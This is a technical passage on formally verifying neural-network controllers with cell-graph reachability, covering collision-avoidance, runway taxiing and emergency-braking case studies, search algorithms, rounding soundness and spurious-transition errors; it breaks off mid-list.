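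They wanted to prove that the car reaches the top from every starting state, which is harder than proving that it avoids something. A cell that is its own successor makes such a proof impossible, so they split cells until none were. Most of the extra cells were at the bottom of the valley; at low speeds, where the position barely changes from one step to the next; and near p = 0.4, where the engine only just overcomes gravity.

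With three actions per cell, the final grid required about a million queries. The study compared three ways of answering them, each on a single processor.

| Method | Cell-action pairs found | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random samples per cell | 344,126 | 172.9 |
| ReluVal | 344,127 | 73.0 |
| Reluplex | 344,130 | 57,360 |

ReluVal tracks intervals symbolically and splits them when the bounds are too loose. Reluplex, an SMT solver that extends the simplex method to ReLU networks, took nearly 16 hours and reported three actions that the network does not choose in the relevant cells. Sampling missed an action and was slower than ReluVal.

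The counts also show that bounding the network's outputs lost little precision in this case. There are only 2,604 more pairs than cells, so fewer than one percent of the cells have more than one possible action. For the rest, the first stage identified the action exactly.

Every cell was a possible initial state, and the set of reachable cells shrank until only the goal remained. Computing these sets took a couple of seconds, far less time than bounding the network. The proof still worked with disturbances up to w = 0.25. In 10,000 simulations with a disturbance that always opposed the engine at full strength, the car reached the goal whenever w was below 0.5. The controller's real limit must therefore lie between 0.25 and 0.5. Julian and Kochenderfer attribute part of the gap to over-approximation and suggest that smaller cells could narrow it. Random disturbances with an average of zero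 did not change the simulated arrival times, so testing with them would not have helped find the limit.

### VerticalCAS

The second problem was VerticalCAS, a simplified collision-avoidance system inspired by an early prototype of the ACAS X family. Once a second, it tells a pilot whether to climb, descend or do neither. The state is the other aircraft's relative altitude, the pilot's climb rate, the previous advice and the time τ until the aircraft are no longer separated horizontally. At τ = 0 they must be more than 100 feet apart vertically. The other aircraft flies level throughout.

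The system can give nine different pieces of advice, and it uses a separate network for each possible previous piece of advice. Julian and Kochenderfer divided altitude and climb rate into cells, with finer divisions near zero altitude difference, and used whole seconds for τ. This produced 3.65 million cells. Checking all nine pieces of advice in each cell took 32.8 million Reluplex queries and 175 CPU-hours.

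The plant stage also had to allow for pilots following the same advice more or less sharply. An instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, for example, could produce any acceleration between a quarter and a third of gravity until the aircraft reaches that rate. Under these assumptions, the analysis proved that the aircraft would be far enough apart at τ = 0. When the assumed maximum acceleration rose to half of gravity, the reachable set overlapped the collision zone and the proof failed.

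The proof also failed for a pilot who may react up to three seconds late. To model the delay, Julian and Kochenderfer tracked the most recent advice leading to each cell and let the pilot follow any of it. They found a plausible sequence of events behind the failure. One aircraft, slightly below the other, is told to descend, but its pilot keeps climbing and ends up above the other. The system then advises a climb, just as the pilot begins to obey the old instruction to descend. This can repeat until the aircraft meet. Julian and Kochenderfer changed the system so that it could reverse its advice only once, and the proof succeeded again. To model this rule, they also had to count reversals.

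Every transition reduces τ by one second, so the graph contains no cycles and no path is longer than 40 steps. The proof is therefore bounded, which is enough for a single encounter.

VerticalCAS was still a competition problem in 2026. Sasaki and colleagues report that three tools dealt with individual cases in under 0.4 seconds each, but those cases were much smaller. The initial altitude difference varied by only four feet, the horizon was ten steps, and the tools fixed the pilot's acceleration instead of allowing a range. The tools also found violations from some starting climb rates. These violations do not contradict the 2019 proof, because the competition requires vertical separation at every step, even while the aircraft are at least 15 seconds apart horizontally.

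### Tolerances and rounding

Reluplex returned three extra actions because of a numerical tolerance. The network chose these actions at points just outside the cells, but close enough for the solver to accept. Tightening the tolerance removed the extra actions. This error could only add edges to the graph. The dangerous error is for a solver to wrongly declare an action impossible, which leaves out a real edge.

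Competition results suggest that such mistakes deserve attention. Ladner and colleagues list eight tools with at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample. α,β-CROWN and CORA had one each, nnenum had 58 and NeuralSAT had 94. Agate, an unfinished newcomer, had 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Not all of these were false proofs, but the organisers usually do not know the right answer, so a false proof may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. One set of test problems therefore contains hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with standard searches.

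The organisers also changed their rules on tolerances. In earlier years, a counterexample could violate the stated limits slightly, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy its limits exactly. If its output misses a limit by up to 0.0001, the counterexample still earns points but no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. Eventually, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

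Even a verifier with no such errors may prove something about the wrong network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish between the network as a function of real numbers, which verifiers analyse, and the network that runs on a particular machine, where the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In double precision with downward rounding, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next.

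Szász and colleagues exploited this by building networks that detect the precision or order of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the output of these networks as deployed. Rounding the bounds outwards alone guarantees only that the interval contains the exact mathematical result. To guarantee that it also contains the machine's result, the analyst must also know which order of operations produces the most extreme values.

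These were deliberate attacks, and an ordinary controller is unlikely to contain such a mechanism. But if a controller picks the action with the highest score and two scores are almost equal, a tiny rounding difference can still change the action, which has a large effect on the plant. To guard against this, the analyst can keep every action whose score could come within a small margin of the highest, with a margin large enough to cover the worst rounding error for any order of operations the hardware might use. For a continuous command, the analyst can widen the output range by the same kind of margin. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as another option, because its rounding error can be bounded in advance.

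## Reading a safety proof off the graph

Once a program has the edges, it no longer needs the plant or the network. It only has to check whether any path leads from an initial cell to an unsafe one. It can search forward from the initial cells or backward from the unsafe ones, and the outside cell counts as unsafe either way.

### Searching forward

The forward search collects every cell that a path from an initial cell can reach.

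```
reached ← all initial cells
queue ← all initial cells
while queue is not empty:
    take a cell c out of queue
    if c is unsafe: stop with the verdict "inconclusive"
    for each edge c → c′:
        if c′ is not in reached:
            add c′ to reached and to queue
stop with the verdict "safe"
```

A cell joins the queue only when it enters the reached set, and it never leaves that set, so it joins at most once. The search therefore ends, and it follows each edge at most once. Its running time is proportional to the number of nodes plus edges. A simpler program might rescan the whole reached set each round and stop when a round adds nothing. It also ends, because there are finitely many cells and every round but the last adds at least one, but it may follow the same edge many times.

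If the verdict is "safe", the reached cells form a closed safe subgraph, which is a set of safe cells with no edge leading out of it. The states in those cells form an invariant set. No smaller closed set contains the initial cells, because any closed set that contains them must contain their successors, the successors of those, and so on.

The forward search needs edges only for the cells it reaches, so the program can compute each cell's image when the search gets to it. With a small initial set, this can avoid most of the calls to the network verifier, which usually take far longer than the search. If the program records which cell led to each new one, a failed search provides a path from an initial cell to an unsafe one. The analyst can then check whether simulations come near that path.

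### Searching backward

The backward search deletes the unsafe cells, then repeatedly deletes any cell with an edge to a deleted cell until no such cell remains.

```
deleted ← all unsafe cells
queue ← all unsafe cells
while queue is not empty:
    take a cell c′ out of queue
    for each edge c → c′:
        if c is not in deleted:
            add c to deleted and to queue
return every cell that is not in deleted
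```

This is the same procedure with the edges reversed, and ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues run one routine for both directions. Reversing the edges takes a single pass through them. Each cell again joins the queue at most once, so the search ends in time linear in the number of nodes plus edges.

A variant of the scalar example shows the deletions at work. The plant is still x⁺ = 1.2x + u, but the network cannot command more than 0.8 in either direction, so u = −0.8x only for |x| ≤ 1. Above 1 the command stays at −0.8, and below −1 it stays at 0.8. The grid covers [−6, 6] with cells of width 1, and states with |x| > 6 are unsafe. If the tool bounds the network exactly on each cell, the upper half of the graph looks like this:

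| Cell | Computed image | Edges to | Deleted in |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [−0.8, 1.2] | [−1, 0], [0, 1], [1, 2] | – |
| [1, 2] | [0.4, 1.6] | [0, 1], [1, 2] | – |
| [2, 3] | [1.6, 2.8] | [1, 2], [2, 3] | – |
| [3, 4] | [2.8, 4] | [2, 3], [3, 4], [4, 5] | round 3 |
| [4, 5] | [4, 5.2] | [3, 4], [4, 5], [5, 6] | round 2 |
| [5, 6] | [5.2, 6.4] | [5, 6], outside | round 1 |

The lower half is a mirror image, so the six cells that cover [−3, 3] remain. The true set of safe starts is [−4, 4]. Above 4 the controller is too weak. The next state, 1.2x − 0.8, is larger than x, so the state grows until it passes 6. Deleting [4, 5] and [5, 6] is therefore correct. The search deletes [3, 4] only because the state 4, which never moves, belongs to both [3, 4] and [4, 5].

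The surviving cells form the largest closed safe subgraph. They are all safe, and none has an edge to a deleted cell, so they form a closed safe subgraph. To see that it is the largest, take any closed safe subgraph S and suppose the search deletes some of its cells. The first cell of S to be deleted is safe, so it must have an edge to a cell that was deleted earlier. But S is closed, so that earlier cell is also in S, which is a contradiction. The search therefore deletes no cell of S, and all of S survives.

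The two searches therefore always agree. If the forward search returns "safe", its reached set is a closed safe subgraph, so all of its cells, including the initial ones, survive the backward search. Conversely, if all the initial cells survive the backward search, no path from them can leave the surviving cells, so the forward search never reaches an unsafe cell.

The forward search checks one initial set, while the backward search finds all provably safe starting cells. Julian and Kochenderfer tried different initial sets with the forward method to learn how late HorizontalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to turn left or right, could start reacting to another aircraft. One initial set left out positions from which the other aircraft could come within 2,000 feet during 20 seconds of straight flight, and the result was inconclusive. When they raised the 20 seconds to 24,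 the proof succeeded. A backward search would have found every provably safe starting cell at once, but it needs the edges of the whole graph, which had 74.1 million cells.

### Cells that no controller can save

A deleted cell may be dangerous, or it may just not have been proved safe. A stricter rule can identify some of the dangerous ones. The program first marks the outside cell and all cells that lie entirely in the unsafe set. It then marks any cell whose edges all lead to marked cells, and repeats this step. Since the edges include every real move, every trajectory from a marked cell eventually becomes unsafe. In the example, the rule marks none of the cells of width 1, because [5, 6] has an edge to itself. With cells a quarter as wide, it marks everything above 5.5.

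Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026) apply both kinds of rule to a different problem in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*. In their systems, the neural network is part of the plant model, and the command can be any value in a given box. A set of states is controlled invariant if, from every state in it, at least one permitted command keeps the next state in the set. The largest such set contains every state from which an ideal controller could satisfy the constraints forever.

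Their algorithm starts with one box that covers the whole permitted region. It keeps a box if a single command sends the box's entire computed image into the current set. Otherwise it splits the box in half and tries again, discarding any failed box narrower than a chosen limit. It repeats this until the set stops changing. This is the backward search, except that one working command is enough to keep a box. A companion algorithm uses the stricter rule and removes a box if, for every permitted command, the image lies outside the permitted region or in boxes already removed. Both algorithms end after finitely many steps because the limit allows only finitely many boxes.

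The test has to cover infinitely many commands. To make it finite, Ye and colleagues bound each coordinate of the image by two linear functions of the command. As the command varies, the image box moves and changes size, but the test's result can change only when a side of the image box crosses the boundary of a box in the current set. These crossings divide the space of commands into finitely many regions, so it is enough to test one command from each.

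In a lane-keeping example with two state variables, finding the invariant set took between 0.22 and 3.81 seconds, depending on the steering limit and the resolution. For a boat-like agent in a turbulent flow, with two commands instead of one, it took 79.5 seconds at 1,024 divisions per axis and 2,056 seconds at 4,096. In both examples, the undecided region shrank as the boxes became smaller. The results apply to the network's approximation of the car or the flow, and its difference from the original equations is reported only as an average error.

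The ruled-out region is useful to someone verifying a fixed controller because retraining cannot make any start there safe. Outside that region, a failed proof might be due to either the controller or the cells.

### Sets at a single step

Some tools compute the step set R_t, the cells that a path can occupy after exactly t steps, instead of accumulating all reached cells. They stop when R_t = R_{t−1}. Every successor of a cell in R_t is then also in R_t, so the set is closed and its states form an invariant set.

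This alone does not prove the system safe, because a trajectory could have passed through an unsafe cell before it arrived there. Checking only the final set would miss this. It would also miss a trajectory that left the grid, because the outside cell has no outgoing edges and so disappears from the step sets one step after a path reaches it. Julian and Kochenderfer's algorithm therefore checks that every set along the way is safe.

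The proof needs a closed set because some aircraft encounters do not end. When the VerticalCAS countdown τ reaches zero, the other aircraft may keep flying alongside at the same speed. The countdown then stays at zero, and the aircraft must remain vertically separated. With pilots who accelerate exactly as assumed, the sets stopped changing 29 seconds after the countdown reached zero, by which point the aircraft were at least 530 feet apart vertically. The HorizontalCAS sets took 115 seconds to stop changing.

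Julian and Kochenderfer warn that the step sets may never settle, and suggest looking for a repeating sequence if they don't. In a finite graph the sets must eventually repeat, because each one determines the next and there are only finitely many of them, but this can take a long time. For example, if a graph consists of six separate loops of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 cells, with one initial cell on each loop, the sequence of step sets first repeats after 30,030 steps. An ordinary forward search finds all 41 cells after 12 steps.

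### Cycles and convergence

Step sets are still useful for showing that a controller makes progress, for example that it brings an aircraft back to the centre line. If the initial cells form a closed set, each step set lies inside the one before. The sets shrink until they contain only cells on a cycle or downstream of one. Any other cell drops out because a long enough path must visit some cell twice, so it ends on a cycle or downstream of one.

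Cycles also affect whether the graph can prove that the system must reach a goal. If the cells that paths can visit before reaching the goal contain no cycle, and none of those paths leaves the grid, every trajectory reaches the goal in at most as many steps as there are cells on the longest of these paths. If there is a cycle, a path can go around it forever, so the graph doesn't prove that every trajectory reaches the goal.

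A self-loop is the shortest cycle, and as the first scalar example showed, it blocks a proof of progress but not of safety. Here [2, 3] has a self-loop, although a real trajectory that starts at 3 leaves the cell after four steps, moving to 2.8, 2.56, 2.27 and then 1.93. The graph does not record that each step brings the trajectory closer to the exit, and its edges have no probabilities, so it cannot rule out a path that follows the loop forever. With cells 0.1 wide, the only cycles within [−3, 3] lie in [−0.3, 0.3]. That graph does prove convergence, since every trajectory from [−3, 3] must end up in the smaller interval and stay there.

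For larger graphs, it helps to group cells into strongly connected components. Two cells belong to the same component if paths lead from each to the other. Tarjan's algorithm finds all the components in time linear in the number of nodes plus edges. Merging each component into one node produces a graph without cycles, called the condensation graph. A component is recurrent if it contains at least one edge, which can be a self-loop. Every path that never leaves the grid eventually stays in one recurrent component. The Morse graph shows only the recurrent components and which others each can reach.

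With cells of width 1, the four cells that cover [−2, 2] form a recurrent component with no edges leading out of it. The cell [2, 3] is a recurrent component by itself. The cells [3, 4] and [4, 5] form another, because each has an edge to the other.

Vieira, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *Morse Graphs*, used this analysis to find the states from which a robot controller achieves its task. They prove that if only one recurrent component is reachable from a cell, and no edge leads out of that component, every trajectory from the cell ends up in the component. For a pendulum controller trained by reinforcement learning, they identified 98.5 percent of the states from which the pendulum comes to rest upright. A competing method that trains a neural network as a Lyapunov function found 30 percent and needed about fifty times as many simulation steps. For a learned controller that parks a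 car without reversing, the Morse graph correctly showed success from every state.

Coarse cells can make slow progress look like endless repetition. When the car arrives at its goal facing the wrong way, it drives a loop to correct its heading. On a coarse grid, these loops appeared as a large ring-shaped recurrent component, and smaller cells shrank it to an area around the goal. With a conventional controller, the grid was still too coarse. One component covered 74 percent of the state space, and the method could not identify any of the states from which the car succeeds.

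Vieira and colleagues simulate the system from each corner of a cell and draw a ball around each result, rather than bounding the plant and network with a verifier. If one step of the system stretches distances by at most a factor of L and the cell has diameter d, a radius of Ld/2 is sufficient, because every state in the cell lies within d/2 of a corner. The graph is therefore sound only if L is large enough, and in practice they have only an estimate. The argument also requires the motion to depend continuously on the state, which rules out many controllers that switch between a few discrete actions.

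Later work gives up more of the guarantee in order to handle complicated robots. Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *MORALS*, trained a network to compress the 67 state variables of a simulated humanoid into two, and built the graph in the compressed space. The robot failed to stand up from nine percent of the test starts where the method predicted success. The paper acknowledges that its estimate is not conservative. Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *V-MORALS*, took the same approach with sequences of camera images.

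Aladin and colleagues also use a weaker definition of the region from which the system reaches an attractor, including every cell with some path to it. They describe this as a formal guarantee, but a cell with a path to the attractor can also have a path that leads elsewhere. In the scalar example, [3, 4] has one path to the centre and another off the grid. A proof needs a condition on all paths. *Topological Dynamics via Learned Hybrid Systems* (2025) uses such a condition, requiring that, after some number of steps, every cell the system could be in belongs to the attractor's component or lies downstream of it.

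### The taxiing aircraft

Katz and colleagues used both directions of search on their taxiing aircraft. They wanted to prove that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and that it steers towards the centre line. A camera on the right wing takes a picture once a second, and a network estimates the distance from the centre line, p̂, and the heading error, θ̂. The steering angle is then

φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂,

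with distances in metres and angles in degrees. The aircraft holds this angle for one second. The equations of motion are the ones given earlier, with a time step of 0.05 seconds, so the model updates the position and heading twenty times for each command. One edge of the cell graph corresponds to a full second.

The network that stands in for the camera is the generator from a generative adversarial network, in which one network is trained to produce images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Besides p and θ, the generator receives two numbers, called latent variables, that account for differences between images taken from the same position. Each ranges from −0.8 to 0.8.

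Two simplifications made the system small enough to verify. The controller works on greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels, reduced from colour images of 200 by 360, and a compact network replaces the original image generator, which it was built to imitate. Joining this network to the controller gives a single ReLU network with four inputs, so the verification does not have to cover all possible images. The bounds on each cell allow for every pair of latent values, and the values may change from one second to the next. The proof therefore covers any sequence of images that the generator can produce.

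Cai and colleagues, who later repeated the analysis, report that the 16,384-cell grid covers 11 metres to either side of the centre line and 30 degrees of heading error in either direction. Each cell therefore covers about 17 centimetres of position and just under half a degree of heading.

For the first property, the unsafe cells are those more than 10 metres from the centre line, and the backward search maps the safe starting cells. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues repeated this analysis and proved 90 percent of the cells safe. An aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway stays on it if its heading error is small enough. Some of the other cells are actually dangerous, because an aircraft near the edge that points sharply outwards cannot turn in time.

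For the second property, Katz and colleagues started from all cells within 10 metres of the centre line and 10 degrees of the right heading, and computed the step sets. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues report that these sets contracted around the centre line and stopped changing after 20 seconds. When they repeated the analysis themselves, the sets also settled after 20 seconds, and when Cai and colleagues repeated it, the sets settled after 22. Cai and colleagues' final set contained 661 cells, or four percent of the grid, and more precise methods have since reduced it further.

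These starting cells show why convergence does not imply safety. Suppose the aircraft starts 10 metres from the centre line, heading 10 degrees outwards. With perfect estimates, the controller steers 11.8 degrees back, but a second later the aircraft is about 35 centimetres past the 10-metre limit. It then returns and converges like the others. The forward sets correctly show that it ends up near the centre, but only the backward map or a check of the earlier sets shows that it may leave the runway first.

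The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to draw a wet runway or a long shadow, the proof does not apply to them. Katz and colleagues provide a recall metric to evaluate how well the generator captures the plausible images. For image generators, recall usually means the share of real images that have a close match among the generated ones. With a recall of 90 percent, for example, one real image in ten would have no close match, and the proof would offer no assurance about the controller's response to it. High recall is encouraging, but it can only test images that somebody has collected. Even when an image has a close match, the network may issue a different command for each, since small changes to an image can sometimes alter a network's output considerably.

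For the safety proof, it is enough that the steering command for every real image lies within the bounds computed for the aircraft's current cell. The generated images need not look real. An analyst can test the bounds by running the controller on recorded images for which the aircraft's position and heading are known. If a command falls outside them, the graph may be missing an edge for a move the real aircraft can make, even if the generated images look real.

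## Transitions that the real system never makes

A spurious transition is an edge of the cell graph, or a path of edges, that no real trajectory follows. Cai and colleagues trace these transitions to two kinds of error. One-step error is the part of a cell's computed image that lies outside its true image. Multi-step error builds up because every step restarts from whole cells instead of the states the system has reached. Tighter bounds on the network and the plant reduce one-step error but cannot remove multi-step error.

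### Error within a single step

One-step error can be large, as in the taxiing aircraft example from Katz and colleagues. The controller steers back harder when the heading error is larger, but separate bounds on the network and the plant ignore this link.

Take the cell from the earlier calculation, with p between 2.0 and 2.2 metres and θ between 4.0 and 4.5 degrees, and assume that the network estimates both values perfectly. At such small angles, the heading error after one second is close to θ + φ, where φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ. Bounding φ first gives a range 0.37 degrees wide. Adding the cell's own half degree makes the range of next headings 0.87 degrees wide. Substituting the formula for φ before computing any bounds gives

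θ⁺ ≈ 0.56θ − 0.74p,

and this range is only 0.43 degrees wide.

Enclosing the image in a box adds more error. The true image of this cell is a slanted four-sided shape, because a larger p raises the next position but lowers the next heading. It fills about 60 percent of the smallest axis-aligned box around it, and about 30 percent of the box that the separate bounds produce. If the plant is more strongly nonlinear, the image has curved sides and may fit its box even less well. The graph gets a spurious edge to every cell that touches the box but not the true image.

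### Error from restarting at every step

Multi-step error remains even if every image is exact. In the scalar example x⁺ = 0.4x, two real edges formed a path from [−2, −1] through [−1, 0] to [0, 1] that no trajectory follows.

This error is worst when the system moves only a short distance per step. Suppose one state variable increases at a speed of at most s, the control period is Δ, and the cells have width w. The variable then increases by at most sΔ per step. If sΔ is less than w, a state that starts at the lower face of a cell is still in the cell one step later, so the cell has a self-loop. A state at the upper face moves into the next cell, so there is also an edge to that cell. In the graph, the following step can start from anywhere in that next cell, including its upper face, so it can cross into yet another cell. The graph therefore contains a path that advances one cell per step.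 Its apparent speed is w/Δ, which is w/(sΔ) times the real system's top speed.

In general, a path through the cell graph can get ahead of the real system by up to one cell width w per step. A time T contains T/Δ steps, where Δ is the control period, so the total lead can reach wT/Δ. Halving Δ without changing the cells doubles this maximum lead. To keep it constant, w has to shrink in proportion to Δ, which with two state variables means four times as many cells each time Δ halves.

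ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues measured the effect on the taxiing aircraft. They kept the grid of 16,384 cells and changed only how often the controller acts.

| Control frequency | Share of the state space proved safe |
|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 90% |
| 2 Hz | 89% |
| 10 Hz | 76% |
| 100 Hz | 0% |

More frequent control is usually better, so the fall reflects the analysis. A rough calculation with perfect estimates and exact images suggests why the proof fails. Each cell covers 0.47 degrees of heading. At 100 Hz, an aircraft 10 metres from the centre line turns back by only 0.07 degrees per step, so the graph contains paths on which the heading never leaves its cell. Each step can also carry the path into the next position cell, 17 centimetres further out. Such a path gets from the centre line to the 10-metre limit in about 0.6 seconds with a heading error of less than half a degree. At 10 Hz,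 the aircraft turns back by 0.74 degrees per step at the same distance, so the heading has to leave its cell. The path then stops moving outward about 6 metres from the centre line, well inside the limit.

### A car that creeps forward forever

Cai and colleagues met the same problem in an emergency-braking system. A car approaches a stopped vehicle, and a network sets the braking force from a camera image and the car's speed. The state consists of the distance d to the obstacle, from 0 to 60 metres, and the speed v, from 0 to 30 metres per second. With deceleration a, the plant is

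d⁺ = d − vΔ,

v⁺ = v − aΔ,

and Δ is 0.05 seconds. The car has to stop before d reaches zero. A grid of 100 by 100 cells covers the state space, so each cell is 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second.

The cell that should be easiest to prove safe contains the slowest cars at the greatest distance, with d between 59.4 and 60 metres and v between 0 and 0.3 metres per second. A car in this cell moves at most 0.015 metres in one step. But if it starts at the near face, it crosses into the next cell, and in the graph it could then be anywhere in that cell, which can turn this small move into one of 0.6 metres.

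Speed causes a similar problem. If one step of braking doesn't stop every car in the cell, the graph again allows for every speed up to 0.3 metres per second. A path can then reach the obstacle without stopping, in 99 steps, or about five seconds. A real car at 0.3 metres per second would need more than three minutes, even if it never braked.

With edges that cover one control step, Cai and colleagues could not prove a single one of the 10,000 cells safe.

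### Composing the network with the plant

To address one-step error, they tried two versions of composition, which means analysing the network and the plant as a single function from the current state to the next.

The simpler version adds the plant to the network as one more layer and uses a network verifier to bound the next state. This suits the braking system, whose plant is linear. It failed on the taxiing aircraft, even though α,β-CROWN supports sines and tangents. The tool's initial bounds on the steering angle were so loose that they extended past 90 degrees, where the tangent is unbounded, so it could not compute finite bounds on the next heading.

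For the aircraft, they therefore used nnenum's exact analysis, in which each piece of the output records which states produce which commands. They then replaced the plant's equations with a linear approximation around the centre of each piece and added an interval large enough to cover the error. Finally, they checked which cells the resulting pieces touch, without first enclosing the pieces in a box.

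From one test cell, the original method found 18 successors and the composed method found 13. The other five were spurious.

If a network is too large for exact analysis, the verifier has to approximate it, and composition cannot recover the lost precision. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) notes a related problem in controllers that use cameras, where a network that stands in for the camera introduces error from the image layer at every step.

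### Unrolling several steps

Composition still leaves multi-step error, because the analysis restarts from whole cells after each step. Cai and colleagues restart less often by unrolling the loop. They chain together m copies of the network and plant and compute where states in a cell can end up after m steps, without rounding up to whole cells in between.

In the scalar example, two steps multiply the state by 0.16. The two-step image of [−2, −1] is [−0.32, −0.16], which lies inside [−1, 0], so the spurious path to [0, 1] disappears. But the analysis then restarts from the whole of [−1, 0]. That cell contains the state 0, which also belongs to [0, 1], so the next two-step edge reaches [0, 1]. Unrolling makes restarts less frequent but does not eliminate them.

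On the taxiing aircraft, the improvement was large.

| Method | Cells reachable from one cell at step two | Cells in the final set |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds | 55 | 661 |
| Composed, one step | 40 | 383 |
| Composed, two steps | 25 | 240 |

Under the same convergence test as before, the original method's final set is 2.75 times as large as the one from two-step unrolling. All three methods show that the aircraft converges, so on this task the extra precision only gives a tighter bound on where it ends up.

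The precision determined whether the proof succeeded on two harder variants. When Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of the cells, both one-step methods produced sets that left the taxiway after three seconds, while the two-step method proved the aircraft safe. With a less-trained controller, which converges more slowly, the original method failed after 15 seconds, but composition alone was enough for a proof.

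Analysing all the taxiing cells took 51 hours of computing time with one composed step and 3,955 hours with two, summed across all machines. The doubled network has more neurons, and each extra step adds two latent variables. Cai and colleagues did not attempt three steps on this system.

### Why the steps in between matter

A graph whose edges each span m steps can miss a violation that occurs partway along an edge. The aircraft that starts at the 10-metre limit and heads outwards is past the limit after one second, but back at about 9.9 metres after two. A two-step edge connects the start directly to the state after two seconds. Both are within the limit, so the graph omits the violation at one second.

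The forward search of Cai and colleagues computes the image of each starting set after 1, 2, …, m steps and checks every image against the unsafe region. Only the m-step image becomes the starting set for the next round. The search stops when a round begins and ends with the same set of cells, S.

This stopping rule gives a proof for all time. If S contains every state that the system can reach from S in m steps, then

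S ∪ Post(S) ∪ Post(Post(S)) ∪ …, up to m − 1 steps from S,

is an invariant set. One more step takes each part of the union into the next part, and takes the last part back into S. The search has already checked over-approximations of all these parts.

The backward search needs a similar change. Its initial list of suspect cells includes the unsafe cells and every cell whose image after 1 to m − 1 steps touches the unsafe region. The search then follows m-step edges backwards from the whole list. This finds every cell from which a trajectory can become unsafe. Suppose a trajectory becomes unsafe at step k, and write k = qm + r, with r between 0 and m − 1. After q edges, the trajectory is in a cell from which it becomes unsafe r steps later. That cell is on the list, so the search finds the starting cell.

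### What unrolling achieved in braking

The braking networks were too large for exact analysis, so Cai and colleagues added the plant as a final layer and used α,β-CROWN. They needed only the range of cells in which the next state could lie, not precise output bounds. They started with the range where simulated states landed and widened it until α,β-CROWN proved that no next state could fall outside it.

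Simulations of a convolutional controller acting 20 times a second, 5,000 from each of the 10,000 cells, produced at least one collision from 3,463 cells. No method can prove those cells safe. Of the other 6,537, the cell graph method proved none safe with one-step edges, 384 with two-step edges and 2,669 with three-step edges, which left 3,868 inconclusive.

They then slowed the controller down. The number of cells with simulated collisions rose by 1.7 percent at 10 Hz and by 4.4 percent at 5 Hz, but the number of provably safe cells rose far more. All nine results show a clear pattern when sorted by the time between restarts.

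| Time between restarts | Control frequency and steps per edge | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 20 Hz, one step | 0 |
| 0.10 s | 20 Hz, two steps | 384 |
| 0.10 s | 10 Hz, one step | 390 |
| 0.15 s | 20 Hz, three steps | 2,669 |
| 0.20 s | 10 Hz, two steps | 2,892 |
| 0.20 s | 5 Hz, one step | 2,859 |
| 0.30 s | 10 Hz, three steps | 5,739 |
| 0.40 s | 5 Hz, two steps | 5,883 |
| 0.60 s | 5 Hz, three steps | 6,035 |

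The controller's frequency matters mainly because it determines how often the analysis restarts. The analysis proves almost the same number of cells safe with two-step edges at 20 Hz as with one-step edges at 10 Hz, because it restarts every tenth of a second in both cases. With three-step edges, 38.7 percent of the grid is inconclusive at 20 Hz, 7.4 percent at 10 Hz, and 3.5 percent at 5 Hz.

The creeping car is a likely explanation. A path stops creeping if every car in the slowest row comes to a halt before the analysis restarts. This takes a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, close to an emergency stop, when restarts are 0.05 seconds apart, but only gentle braking at 1 metre per second squared when they are 0.3 seconds apart.

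Cai and colleagues also analysed a controller with transformer layers, the kind used in large language models. Its image generator produces 3,072 values per image, 24 times as many as the one for the taxiing aircraft. At 10 Hz, the method proved 390, 2,890 and 5,707 cells safe with one, two and three steps, nearly the same as for the convolutional controller at that frequency. The network's architecture mainly affected the computing time. Three-step analysis took 374 GPU-hours for the convolutional controller and 3,609 for the transformer.

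These proofs cover hardly more than one image for each distance. Four latent variables vary the generated image at a given distance, and the analysis lets each range only from −0.01 to 0.01. The generators are designed for latent values drawn from a standard normal distribution, and all four values would fall in that range about four times in a billion draws. The proofs show that the method can handle larger networks, but they provide little assurance about braking on a real road.

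### The cells that remained

In 2026, Akinwande and colleagues revisited the 20 Hz controller's 3,868 inconclusive cells and settled 1,116 of them using three overlapping methods.

The most productive method required no analysis of the network. The controller's output cannot fall below zero, and drag slows the car even when it isn't braking, so a cell is safe if a car that never brakes would still stop in time. This argument proved that 1,105 cells are safe whatever the network does. They make up more than a quarter of the cells that the three-step graph could not prove safe, which shows how much information the restarts had discarded.

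The other two methods follow the car from a single starting cell without rounding up to whole grid cells. The first encloses the reachable states in a new box after every step, which still loses the connection between distance and speed. It settled 44 cells. The second keeps linear bounds that link each later state to the starting state across all the steps, and it settled 9. These proofs cover all time because the car eventually stops, so there is a last step to check.

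Akinwande and colleagues expect that the remaining 2,752 cells will also require splitting the analysis according to which neurons are active. Some may contain rare collisions that the simulations missed.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also divides only the set of initial states into cells. It first samples each cell for failures, which finds most of the failing trajectories with little computation, and then applies forward, symbolic and backward analysis to whatever remains. Methods like these avoid the repeated rounding that causes creeping chains, but they give up the finite graph, so they need another argument for systems that never stop.

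### Control without a fixed period

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues kept the graph but no longer tied its edges to the control period. They modelled a taxiing controller as adjusting the steering continuously, so one edge can cover enough time for the aircraft to move a useful distance.

Tools for continuous motion work with differential equations and cannot easily handle a large network inside them. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues therefore replaced the network with a simple local model for each cell:

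A·x + b + U_low ≤ π(x) ≤ A·x + b + U_high.

The matrix A and the constant b describe a linear controller, and the margins U_low and U_high are supposed to bound its difference from the network.

1. Simulate random trajectories from the cell over one time step, and draw a region around their start and end points.
2. Enlarge the region, in case the simulations missed the extremes.
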